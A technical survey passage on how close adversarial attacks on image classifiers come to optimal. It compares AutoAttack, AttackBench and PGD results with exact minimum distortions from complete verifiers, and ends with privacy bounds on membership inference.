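The left side is the accuracy when each input is given its worst result across all the attacks, and the right side is the accuracy under the single best attack. Both are upper bounds on robust accuracy, but the left one is tighter whenever the attacks succeed on different inputs. Five of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results show how much the attacks differ.

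| Model | Cross-entropy | Logits ratio | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| 2 | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| 3 | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| 4 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| 5 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

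Cross-entropy looks far stronger than FAB on model 3 but far weaker on model 4. FAB found no adversarial images on model 5, where it left accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on clean images. The logits-ratio attack was the most dependable. It was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on at least one model. On model 2, the logits-ratio attack and FAB left nearly the same accuracy but fooled the model on partly different images, so combining all four attacks lowered accuracy by another two points.

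AutoAttack left lower accuracy than the original papers had reported on 48 of 49 models without randomness. The reduction was over 10 points for 13 models and over 30 for eight. On the remaining model, AutoAttack left 52.84% accuracy, while the original evaluation, which used a version of PGD with 180 restarts, left 52.81%. These results show that many published evaluations were far from optimal, but they don't bound how far AutoAttack itself is from optimal. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimal test for new defences and don't claim that it is the ultimate attack.

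### A fixed standard

RobustBench made AutoAttack its standard test. The main advantage is that results are comparable, because every model faces the same attack with the same settings. The organisers run the test, so a defence's designers can't choose settings that make it look stronger. A common test still matters because measured accuracy depends on the attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy for one training method under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. A competing paper that used only PGD would have had an advantage of almost nine points.

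Outside the ranking, researchers sometimes change the standard attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the steps from 100 to 40, which raised the accuracies by about half a point. The paper argues that comparisons remain fair because every model faced the same attack. But a weaker attack may miss more adversarial examples on one model than on another, so small differences between models could still change under the full attack.

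RobustBench admits only models that have usable gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation while classifying. Croce and colleagues say that the excluded defences often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard attack evaluates them reliably.

AutoAttack can also fail on models that meet the conditions. It left model 5 in the table with 18.50% accuracy. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered this to 7.40%, so AutoAttack had been at least 11 points from optimal. This case prompted RobustBench's organisers to add a warning flag that appears when Square Attack further lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points. They also list the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved on each model and invite outside researchers to submit better results.

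A fixed attack also gives designers a fixed target. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, studied a defence that adds a dummy class for every real one. Its training steers adversarial images of cats into the dummy class for cats, which the defence then converts back to "cat". With $K$ real classes, class $y$ has the dummy $y+K$, and the model errs only if

$$\max(z_y, z_{y+K}) \;<\; \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i .$$

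AutoAttack searches for an input that raises any other logit above $z_y$. The easiest way to do this is to raise the dummy class's logit, $z_{y+K}$, but that leaves the final label correct. Yu and colleagues instead lowered the logits of the true class and its dummy together, adjusting the weight on each during the search. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 29.52%, compared with 58.61% under AutoAttack. The defence doesn't rely on masked gradients or randomness, so RobustBench's conditions wouldn't exclude it.

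Adapting an attack to a defence can be partly automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that searches for a suitable attack for each defence. On ten of 24 models, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or better. But according to the paper, such a program can't invent truly new attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues hold that adaptive attacks can't be automated at all. The dummy-class defence supports their caution, because the attacker first has to notice what counts as an error.

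A ranking of models at one budget can mislead even if every measurement is exact, because one model may be more robust to small changes and another to large ones. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking.

Researchers still treated AutoAttack as the standard in 2025 and 2026. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) both say it is regarded as the most reliable test, and *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for robustness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites complaints that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution, but uses it anyway because of its importance in the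 field. Easy detection is a reason to question the threat model, but it doesn't affect whether the attack is near-optimal within that model.

### AttackBench

AttackBench tests attacks, unlike RobustBench, which tests defences. Cinà and colleagues collected 102 implementations of about 20 attacks from six public libraries and the attack designers' own code, and ran them on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. They report 815 experiments, but their breakdown by dataset adds up to 650.

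AttackBench limits every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per input, which it counts by wrapping the model in code. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, which ends the search without crashing the attack. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found so far, so an attack loses nothing by returning its last point instead of its best. For attacks that need a fixed perturbation budget, AttackBench tries ten budgets within the same limit, searching for the smallest that works.

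For each input, AttackBench takes the smallest distortion that any attack found. These pooled results stand in for the optimum. Plotting the accuracy left by an attack against the budget gives a curve that falls faster for stronger attacks. Let $S_a$ be the area under the curve for attack $a$, $S_*$ the area for the pooled results, and $\rho$ the accuracy on clean inputs. All areas run from zero to $\varepsilon_0$, the smallest budget at which the pooled results leave no input correctly classified. The optimality score is

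$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - S_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - S_*} .$$

An attack scores 1 if it matches the pooled results everywhere and 0 if it breaks nothing within $\varepsilon_0$. Its overall score is the average over the models.

Suppose the pool contains attacks A and B, and a model classifies four clean inputs correctly.

| Distortion needed | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
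| Attack A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Attack B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Pooled best | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Here $\rho = 1$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 5$. The area under each curve equals the average distortion, with anything above 5 counted as 5. It is 3 for both attacks and 2.75 for the pooled best, so each attack scores (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.75), or 0.89.

Suppose the pooled best needs twice the necessary distortion on every input, so the true minimums are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.5. Both attacks still score 0.89, because the score measures distance from the best known attack and its formula doesn't contain the true minimum. If somebody added an optimal attack to the pool, $\varepsilon_0$ would drop to 2.5 and the scores of A and B to 0.44 and 0.22, though neither attack had changed. Researchers can replace the pooled best with the true optimum only on networks small enough to solve exactly.

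High scores can also hide differences between attacks. Adding a fifth input on which both A and B need a distortion of 50 raises $\varepsilon_0$ to 50 and both scores to 0.99, even though the attacks are still as far from the pooled best on the first four inputs.

Under ℓ∞, PGD with automatic step sizes and targeted classes led with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. Under ℓ0, σ-zero, which tries to change as few pixels as possible, led with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. Under ℓ2, DDN, which adjusts the direction and size of the change separately, led on both datasets. Under ℓ1, PDPGD led on CIFAR-10 with 93.2%, but a version of PGD with automatic step sizes narrowly beat it on ImageNet, taking about three times as long. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

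Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors. The original code for the BB attack crashed unless every input in a batch was misclassified at the start. DeepFool in the library Torchattacks failed on certain labels, and an ℓ0 attack in Foolbox crashed while projecting its result back onto the allowed set. Foolbox's version of BB ran, but on CIFAR-10 it fooled the models on at most 43% of inputs even with no limit on the distortion. Its low score therefore probably comes from faulty setup or code, and is little evidence against the method.

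No attack scored 100% overall, so each missed smaller changes that others had found. Scionis and colleagues therefore combined attacks, using a procedure that repeatedly assigns more queries to whichever attack raises the average score most per extra query. The procedure can include an attack that ranks low by itself if it does well where the others do badly. They chose the combinations on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries, the combinations scored at least as high as AutoAttack on all 13 models under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞.

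This comparison somewhat favours the new combinations, because their attacks came from the pool that defines a score of 100% and because Scionis and colleagues had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from about ten budgets per model. The result is still good evidence that AutoAttack misses some small distortions, particularly under ℓ2, where the new combinations were already ahead on 12 models with 4,000 queries.

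### When agreement is informative

If several attacks leave a model with about the same accuracy, one might conclude that they have missed few breakable images. Ecologists reason similarly when they estimate the number of fish in a pond from the overlap between two catches. Suppose one attack fools a model on 60 images and another on 50, with 40 images in common. The first attack found 80% of the second attack's images. If the two succeed independently, the first also found about 80% of all breakable images, so there are about 75 in total. Together the attacks found 70, so they missed about five.

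If the two attacks had found exactly the same images, the estimated number of missed images would be zero. But attacks usually find the same easy images and miss the same hard ones, so the true number missed is probably higher than the estimate. The overlap gives no information about images that the same obstacle hides from both attacks.

The dummy-class defence is such an obstacle. On one version of it, PGD left 60.64% accuracy, AutoAttack 56.80% and another recent attack, MIFPE, 63.10%. These results are within seven points of each other, but Yu and colleagues' attack left 35.60% after 100 steps and 26.42% in a 1,000-step version. AutoAttack's four methods search in very different ways, but that didn't help because they all had the same wrong objective.

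On Mądry and colleagues' model, AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks gave robust accuracies within half a percentage point of each other. Their objectives differ, and FAB solves the minimum-distortion problem, so a single bad loss function or step size is unlikely to have limited all three. But they all follow the gradients of the same network. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, but it left the model with 53.10% robust accuracy, so its failures add little evidence that the other attacks are near-optimal. This agreement can't rule out adversarial examples like those that Zhou and colleagues hid from both PGD and AutoAttack.

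Agreement between similar attacks is even weaker evidence. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA, an attack that uses no restarts or adaptive step sizes, gives the same robustness estimates as AutoAttack. This suggests that AutoAttack's more elaborate search rules may not be necessary. The agreement is less useful as a check on AutoAttack's results, because both attacks use gradients to target the wrong classes one at a time.

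*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests SAFER, a defence for models that keep adjusting themselves to new data after training. The attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and transfers them to the defended one. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowered the undefended model's accuracy from 4.98% to 2.69%, while SAFER's protection held. The paper concludes only that the earlier result didn't depend on PGD. Both attacks used the substitute model, so these results don't show how well SAFER resists an attacker who targets it directly. The paper tests that case separately and describes such an attacker as an open challenge.

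## Measuring attacks against exact solutions

On a small neural network, a program can find the smallest change to an input that fools the model and prove that no smaller one does. Comparing an attack's result with this minimum, on the same network and inputs, measures the attack's optimality gap directly, whereas comparing it with other attacks measures only its distance from the best known result. Studies that measured the gap this way found that good attacks are usually close to the optimum but sometimes miss it by a wide margin. The exact method took too long on some inputs, and those may be the ones on which attacks do worst.

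### How a complete verifier finds the optimum

Exact results come from complete verifiers, which, given enough time, either prove that no change within a budget fools the model or return a change that does. An incomplete verifier is faster, but on some inputs it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample.

Most complete verifiers work on networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit takes a weighted sum $z$ of the previous layer's outputs and passes on $h = \max(z, 0)$. The weighted sums are linear, and so is an ℓ∞ budget, which requires each pixel to stay within ε of its original value. Without the ReLUs, finding the strongest attack would be a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with many variables.

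Tjeng and colleagues deal with each ReLU by adding a variable $a$ that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If $z$ lies between a negative lower bound $l$ and a positive upper bound $u$, the following constraints hold for some $a$ exactly when $h = \max(z, 0)$:

$$h \le z - l(1-a), \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le u\,a, \quad h \ge 0, \quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

When $a = 0$, the last two inequalities force $h = 0$, and $h \ge z$ then requires $z \le 0$. When $a = 1$, the first two force $h = z$, and $h \ge 0$ then requires $z \ge 0$. Adding the budget constraint and the condition that some wrong class has the highest logit gives a mixed-integer linear program, which standard commercial software can solve.

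A toy network with one input shows how the solver works. Let $t$ be the change to a single pixel, between −1 and 1, and let the wrong class's logit minus the true class's be

$$r = h_1 - h_2 - 0.3, \qquad h_1 = \max(t, 0), \qquad h_2 = \max(t - 0.2,\, 0).$$

The model errs if $r$ is positive. The solver starts by letting each $a$ take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. The constraints then allow $h_1$ to be as large as $(t+1)/2$. At $t = 0.2$ this gives $h_1 = 0.6$ and $h_2 = 0$, so $r$ appears to reach 0.3. But this isn't a real attack, because $h_1$ is actually 0.2 at that point.

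The solver therefore splits the problem in two. If the first unit is off, $h_1 = 0$ and $r$ is at most −0.3. If it is on, $h_1 = t$ and $r$ is at most −0.1. No change fools the model in either case, so the model is proven robust at this budget. The solver did not need to split on the second unit here, but on a real network it may have to split thousands of times.

The same program can minimise distortion directly. Alternatively, one can find the minimum by bisection, as Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, did with a complete verifier called Reluplex:

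1. Run an ordinary attack. The distortion it finds is the upper limit, and the lower limit is zero.
2. Run the verifier with a budget halfway between the limits.
3. If it returns an adversarial example, lower the upper limit to that example's distortion. If it proves that there is none, raise the lower limit to the midpoint.
4. Repeat until the limits are less than 0.001 apart.

This takes at most six runs of the verifier when the attack's distortion starts at 0.042. Distortions are much larger under the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the changes to all pixels. A starting value of 7.55 can take 13 runs, and each run is slower because the verifier needs an extra ReLU for each of the image's 784 pixels to compute absolute values.

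### What makes exact solutions slow

ReLU networks can compute logical formulas, which is why attacking them optimally is NP-hard. If $p$ and $q$ are each 0 or 1, then $\max(p + q - 1,\, 0)$ computes "p and q", and $1 - p$ computes "not p". *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) uses this to turn a logical formula into a classifier that an attacker can fool exactly when some assignment of true and false to its variables makes the formula true. A method that could quickly find an adversarial example for any ReLU network that has one would therefore quickly solve 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem.

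This result concerns the worst case, since Marro and Lombardi choose networks to suit the proof, regardless of how likely training is to produce them. The exact attack problem is much easier to solve for many trained networks, even though just 60 ReLUs have more than 10¹⁸ possible on/off combinations.

The number of combinations that matter depends on how many units can switch within the budget. If the verifier can show that a unit's input stays positive for every allowed change, the unit is linear over that range. If the input stays negative, the unit always outputs zero. Neither kind of unit needs a binary variable. The verifier can also rule out a wrong class in advance if that class's highest possible logit is below another class's lowest possible one.

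Tjeng and colleagues measured these quantities on networks that classify handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.1 and a time limit of 20 minutes per image for the main search.

| Network | ReLUs | ReLUs that may switch | Wrong classes ruled out, of 9 | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, trained for verification | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Same design, trained on PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
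| Larger convolutional, trained for verification | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer, trained with a different type of proof | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

The network with the fewest units took the longest. The two networks with 4,804 ReLUs differ only in training, yet one took almost 40 times as long as the other. Training for verification minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, which tends to produce units that don't switch.

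The verifier finds out which units can switch by computing bounds on every unit's input. Interval arithmetic is the fastest method. For example, if two pixels each lie between 0 and 1, then twice the first minus the second lies between −1 and 2. Tjeng and colleagues start with this method and use slower, tighter bounds only for units that it leaves undecided. They compute the bounds for changes within the budget, not for all possible images. This restriction cut the mean time on the first network in the table from 58 to 3.5 seconds, and more than 95% of the images then required no splitting.

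### The Carlini-Wagner attack against the true minimum

Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label, was the first to be tested this way. Carlini and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 97% accuracy and fewer than 100 hidden units, and a second version with adversarial training. They targeted all nine wrong labels for each of ten images, making 90 attacks per network and distance measure. These are the results for the attacks on which Reluplex finished.

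| Network and distance | Finished | Mean distortion, attack | Mean distortion, minimum | Mean improvement on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Under ℓ∞, the attack was within about 12% of the minimum on average for both networks. In many individual cases, the minimum was 30% or 40% lower than the attack's distortion. When the minimum is 40% lower, the attack's distortion is 67% larger than necessary.

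The average leaves out the cases that Reluplex couldn't finish, where the attack's distortions were larger. On the ordinary network under ℓ∞, the attack's mean distortion was 0.042 in the 38 finished cases and 0.063 over all 90, so it was about 0.078 in the 52 unfinished ones. The 12% figure therefore describes attacks on inputs for which the network was unusually easy to fool. Including the unfinished cases lowers the mean improvement to 6.0%, but only because the calculation treats the best example found before the time limit as the minimum. The real improvement over all 90 is at least 6.0% and could be much higher.

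The 90 cases also provide less evidence than 90 independent cases would, because they come from only ten images. When the attack did badly on an image for one target label, it often did badly on that image for the others too. For a handwritten 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true minimums were 21% to 47% better than the attack's results. A few more images like this one could have changed the average considerably.

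Comparisons between the two networks are more reliable than either average. In the 35 ℓ∞ cases where Reluplex finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the mean minimum distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's estimates give a similar factor, 4.3, because they are too high by a similar proportion on both networks. The exact values also show that adversarial training reduced the minimum distortion in seven of the 35 cases, by an average of 12.8%.

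### Random restarts and the claim that PGD is universal

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients, would do much better than PGD, because their random restarts kept reaching similar losses. Carlini and colleagues call this the hypothesis that first-order attacks are "universal", and take their 12% average as support for it.

However, their experiments with different starting points are evidence against this argument. When they first moved the image a small step towards the true closest adversarial example, gradient descent converged to that example. Steps in random directions did not help much. In the worst cases, the gradient at first led away from the closest example and towards a worse local minimum.

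Random steps rarely help because, for an image with 784 pixels, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction, with a typical cosine of about 1/28. A thousand random restarts may therefore all miss a small region from which gradient descent would reach the best example. If the restarts all end at similar losses, that may be because the regions leading to those losses are larger than the one leading to the best example.

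The experiment by Carlini and colleagues shows that agreement between restarts can't establish that an attack has found the optimum, even on an ordinary network with nothing to mask its gradients. It doesn't refute the universality claim, because they tested a minimum-distortion attack on a tiny network, whereas Mądry and colleagues used PGD with a fixed budget on larger ones. Gradient descent could also reach the better examples if it started in the right place.

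### How many breakable inputs PGD finds

With a fixed budget, the relevant measure is the share of breakable inputs on which the attack succeeds. An input is breakable if some allowed change makes the model misclassify it. Tjeng and colleagues determined this share for a whole test set of handwritten digits by finding, for every image, either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists within the budget. The table gives their results as accuracies for one convolutional design, trained for verification at four budgets.

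| Budget ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Breakable inputs PGD found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 57% |

The last column counts only images that the model classifies correctly without an attack. At a budget of 0.4, for 22.85% of the test images, some allowed change makes the model misclassify the image. PGD found such a change for 13.09% of the test images, or 57% of the vulnerable ones. At a budget of 0.1, it succeeded on 89% of the vulnerable images. The optimality gap grew from 0.27 percentage points at 0.1 to 9.76 at 0.4, although the network design, dataset and attack type stayed the same. On a different network, trained on PGD examples without proofs, PGD succeeded on 88% of the vulnerable images at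 a budget of 0.1. The high share at small budgets is therefore not unique to networks trained for verification.

Most of the misses were images whose minimum distortion was only just within the budget. PGD succeeds from a starting point only if the gradient leads from there to an adversarial example, and the region of such starting points is usually much smaller when the closest adversarial example is near the edge of the budget than when it is far inside. Tjeng and colleagues gave PGD a single random start for this analysis, so more restarts would probably have found some of the missed examples. Even among images with the same minimum distortion, PGD did worse on the networks trained for larger budgets.

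Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this weakness by training a network to have many adversarial examples just inside the budget, so that it looks robust under PGD but isn't. Zhou and colleagues later showed that this is possible on small networks. Their hidden counterexamples also lie near the edge of the budget.

### When the solver runs out of time

A complete verifier doesn't always finish. On the network with 500 ReLUs in the timing table, the solver reached its time limit for 16.45% of the images. The network's designers had trained it using semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, to bound the worst-case loss.

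PGD left this network with 88.49% accuracy. The solver's adversarial examples lowered that to 85.64%, and it proved 69.19% of the images robust. By the rule of two bounds, PGD was between 2.85 and 19.30 points from optimal. The network designers' incomplete verifier, which suits this kind of training, certified 372 images on which the solver had timed out. Adding these raises the certified share to about 72.9% and reduces PGD's largest possible gap to about 15.6 points.

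Tjeng and colleagues also made the network easier to solve by setting to zero the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its second. The solver then timed out on only 3.23% of images, so the exact robust accuracy had to lie between 81.74% and 84.97%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the original network's robust accuracy is also near the top of its range, but doesn't prove it, because the altered network is a different model.

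The choice of solver also affects the result. On the first network in the timing table, Gurobi, the commercial solver Tjeng and colleagues usually used, settled every image and gave an exact robust accuracy of 95.62%. GLPK, a free solver, timed out on almost 4% of the images, and the adversarial examples it found lowered accuracy only to 96.50%, while PGD lowered it to 95.89%. A complete verifier that stops early can therefore be a weaker attack than PGD.

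### Correcting the result of a pool of attacks

An attack that always overestimates the minimum distortion by 10% would be almost as useful as an exact one, because an evaluator could divide its results by 1.1. Marro and Lombardi tested whether real attacks are this predictable. They trained nine small networks on handwritten digits and nine on CIFAR-10, using ordinary training and two kinds of adversarial training. Each network had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They ran six attacks, including PGD, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's, and also tried random noise, on roughly 2,250 images per dataset. They then compared the smallest distortion any of these found with the exact minimum from Tjeng and colleagues' verifier.

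On average, the pool's distortion was 4.09% above the minimum for digits and 2.21% above it for CIFAR-10. A straight line relating the pool's distortion to the minimum explained more than 99% of the variation between images for both datasets. The experiment took about 45,000 hours of processor time. A faster version of the attacks ran in eight hours on one desktop computer and did about as well, averaging 4.65% and 2.04% above the minimum.

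The correction works well on average for these networks. If the pool finds a distortion of 0.0521 and its average excess is 4.2%, the estimated minimum is 0.0521/1.042, or 0.050. But a corrected figure is neither an adversarial example nor a proof, so it can't settle whether a particular image is safe at a budget of 0.050. The minimum distortion varies greatly from image to image, and a line can explain most of that variation while still being off by a large percentage on a few images with small distortions.

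As in the earlier study, the averages leave out the hardest cases for the solver. Marro and Lombardi excluded 11.95% of the digit examples and 16.30% of the CIFAR-10 examples because the solver hadn't proved its answer optimal. If attacks also do worse on these, the true averages are higher. Another problem is that the correction factor has to come from exact solutions on similar networks, so nobody knows what factor to use where exact solutions are out of reach.

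The choice of attacks in the pool mattered more than their number. Leaving out the random noise and the one-step gradient attack barely changed how predictable the results were. Marro and Lombardi published all the exact and approximate adversarial examples as a dataset called UG100, so designers of a new attack can compare it with the optimum without repeating the computation.

### Why loose proofs leave the question open

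Since complete verifiers are slow, many researchers use incomplete ones, which replace each ReLU with something easier to handle. The usual replacement keeps the output $h$ between the ReLU itself and a straight line above it:

$$\max(z, 0) \;\le\; h \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l} .$$

The solver used these same limits in its first step on the toy network, before it split the problem. If even this larger set of outputs contains no error, the model is robust. If it contains one, as it did for the toy network, the error may not correspond to any real input. An incomplete verifier stops at that point and leaves the image undecided.

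Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a large family of such verifiers, those that relax the network one layer at a time, share a limit on how good they can become. They then used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best possible results within the family. The table gives some of these results, again as accuracies, for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 units each.

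| Training and budget | Left by PGD | Left by the exact solver's examples | Proved by the exact solver | Proved by the best relaxation | Proved by a fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ε = 0.03 | 79.63% | 79.57% | 51.33% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| On PGD examples, ε = 0.1 | 84.14% | 83.75% | 65.63% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| For verification, ε = 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |

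For the network trained on PGD examples, the best relaxation shows only that PGD is within 45.73 points of optimal. With an hour per image, the exact solver narrows the gap to between 0.39 and 18.51 points. For the network trained for verification, the best relaxation limits the gap to 3.85 points, and the exact solver shows it is 1.06 points. PGD might be just as close to optimal on the other two networks, but these proofs can't show it.

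The relaxation is loose partly because it treats each unit in a layer separately, which allows combinations of outputs that no single input can produce. Errors in the bounds for early layers also loosen the bounds for later layers, and every unit that may switch adds some slack. Solving the same relaxation faster or more cleverly can't remove this slack.

The same problem affects distortion. On digits, Salman and colleagues found that PGD's distortions were typically 1.5 to 5 times the distance the relaxations could certify, for networks trained normally or on PGD examples. On CIFAR-10, the ratios were between 1.5 and 2. Both results come from only ten images per dataset.

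### What verifiers can handle now

Modern verifiers combine the two approaches. They use fast relaxations where these are tight enough and split on individual units where they aren't. In 2026, Melis and colleagues used one such verifier, α,β-CROWN, to evaluate seven-layer convolutional networks they had trained for verification. They also attacked the networks with AutoAttack, so their results bound AutoAttack's gap on each network. TinyImageNet, in the last row, is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

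| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy | Largest possible gap | Breakable inputs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 points | At least 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 points | At least 77% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 points | At least 95% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 points | At least 75% |

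The last column is calculated from the others. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack broke 17.00% of the test images, and at most 17.85% are breakable, so it found at least 95% of the breakable images. The lower figures in the other rows don't necessarily mean that AutoAttack did worse there, since some of the uncertified images may be safe. AutoAttack is close to optimal on these networks, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 a better attack could lower accuracy further by less than one percentage point.

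Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 49.80% for Tjeng and colleagues' networks to 65.08% for Melis and colleagues' networks at 2/255, and from 22.40% to 35.84% at 8/255. Better training accounts for part of the increase. The highest certified accuracy at 8/255 that Melis and colleagues list is 40.39%, for a network without ReLUs, designed so that its outputs can't change faster than its input.

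Network size is no longer the main obstacle to finding exact solutions. Carlini and colleagues could solve networks with fewer than 100 hidden units. One of Tjeng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had 107,496 hidden units, and their solver timed out on only 0.31% of the test images. However, that network had been trained for verification and classified only 27.07% of clean images correctly.

Without such training, even a modern verifier may fail to certify any images. Melis and colleagues trained a network of the same seven-layer design on PGD examples at 8/255. It classified 73.55% of clean images correctly, almost 20 points more than the verifiable one, and kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack. But the verifier certified none of the first ten images in time, as with the PGD-trained network at 2/255 described earlier, so it barely helps us judge AutoAttack's result.

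### From small networks to large ones

These results may also hold for larger networks, because the same attacks came close to optimal on several network designs, on two main datasets, and with both ordinary and adversarial training. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack follow gradients in the same way on a network of any size. If they were fundamentally poor optimisers, we would expect large average gaps on small networks too.

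However, researchers can compute exact results only for networks and inputs on which the solver finishes. These tend to have few units that can switch within the budget, which makes the network nearly linear around the image. Gradients are most reliable there, because a single step gives the best attack on a linear classifier. The inputs that are easiest to verify may therefore also be the easiest to attack well. Carlini and colleagues found one piece of evidence against this explanation. Their adversarially trained network was much easier to verify than their undefended one, but the number of units that switched between an image and its adversarial example did not differ significantly between the two.

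There is also no single gap to carry over to larger networks. On one small design, PGD's gap ranged from 0.27 to 9.76 points depending on the budget and the training. Those two factors alone changed the gap 36-fold, so it is hard to predict the gap on a much larger network. Such a network might have more local maxima where an attack can get stuck, or it might offer more routes to an adversarial example. The exact studies don't include networks large enough to tell.

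Exact solutions are also unavailable for many of the defences that are hardest to attack. Tjeng and colleagues' encoding requires every part of the model to be linear or made of linear pieces, and it assumes fixed weights. Defences that draw random numbers or clean images with a diffusion model don't meet these conditions, and standard attacks have failed most badly on them.

To partly get around the size limit, Carlini and colleagues suggest applying a defence to a network small enough to verify. They argue that a defence that fails on a large dataset will probably fail on a small one too, so the verifier can expose its weakness there. An evaluator could also run an attack on a small version of the defended model and compare its results with the exact solution. If the attack misses many breakable inputs, it needs fixing before anyone relies on its results for the full model. If it finds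 nearly all of them, that rules out some coding errors and badly chosen objectives, but the full-sized model may still have local maxima that the small one lacks.

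## Attacks measured against proven limits in privacy and data poisoning

In privacy research, one proof about a training procedure limits how well any attack can do against any model the procedure produces, whatever the model's size. An attack that comes close to this limit is therefore near-optimal. A complete verifier, by contrast, must be run again for each model and input, and it often runs out of time on large networks.

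In a membership inference attack, the attacker examines a trained model and decides whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data. The true positive rate is the share of members (records in the training data) that the attacker correctly identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker mistakes for members. Random guessing makes the two rates equal.

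### A limit on every membership attack

Differential privacy requires a training procedure to be random enough that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any outcome. Let $M$ be the procedure, $D$ and $D'$ two datasets that differ in one record, and $S$ any set of possible trained models. Then

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\eta}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

Here $\eta$ is the privacy parameter, which most papers write as ε, and δ is a small allowance for failure. A smaller $\eta$ means more privacy.

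The limit on attacks follows directly. Let $S$ be the set of models for which the attack answers "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of landing in $S$ is the true positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). So for every attack,

$$\mathrm{TPR} \;\le\; e^{\eta}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \delta .$$

With a privacy parameter of 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false positive rate of 1%, no attack can have a true positive rate above 2.718 × 1% + 0.001%, or 2.72%. Suppose an attack reaches 2.5%. Solving the inequality for the privacy parameter gives ln((0.025 − 0.00001)/0.01), or about 0.92. The true parameter is at least this large and, by the proof, at most 1, so the attack is close to the best possible.

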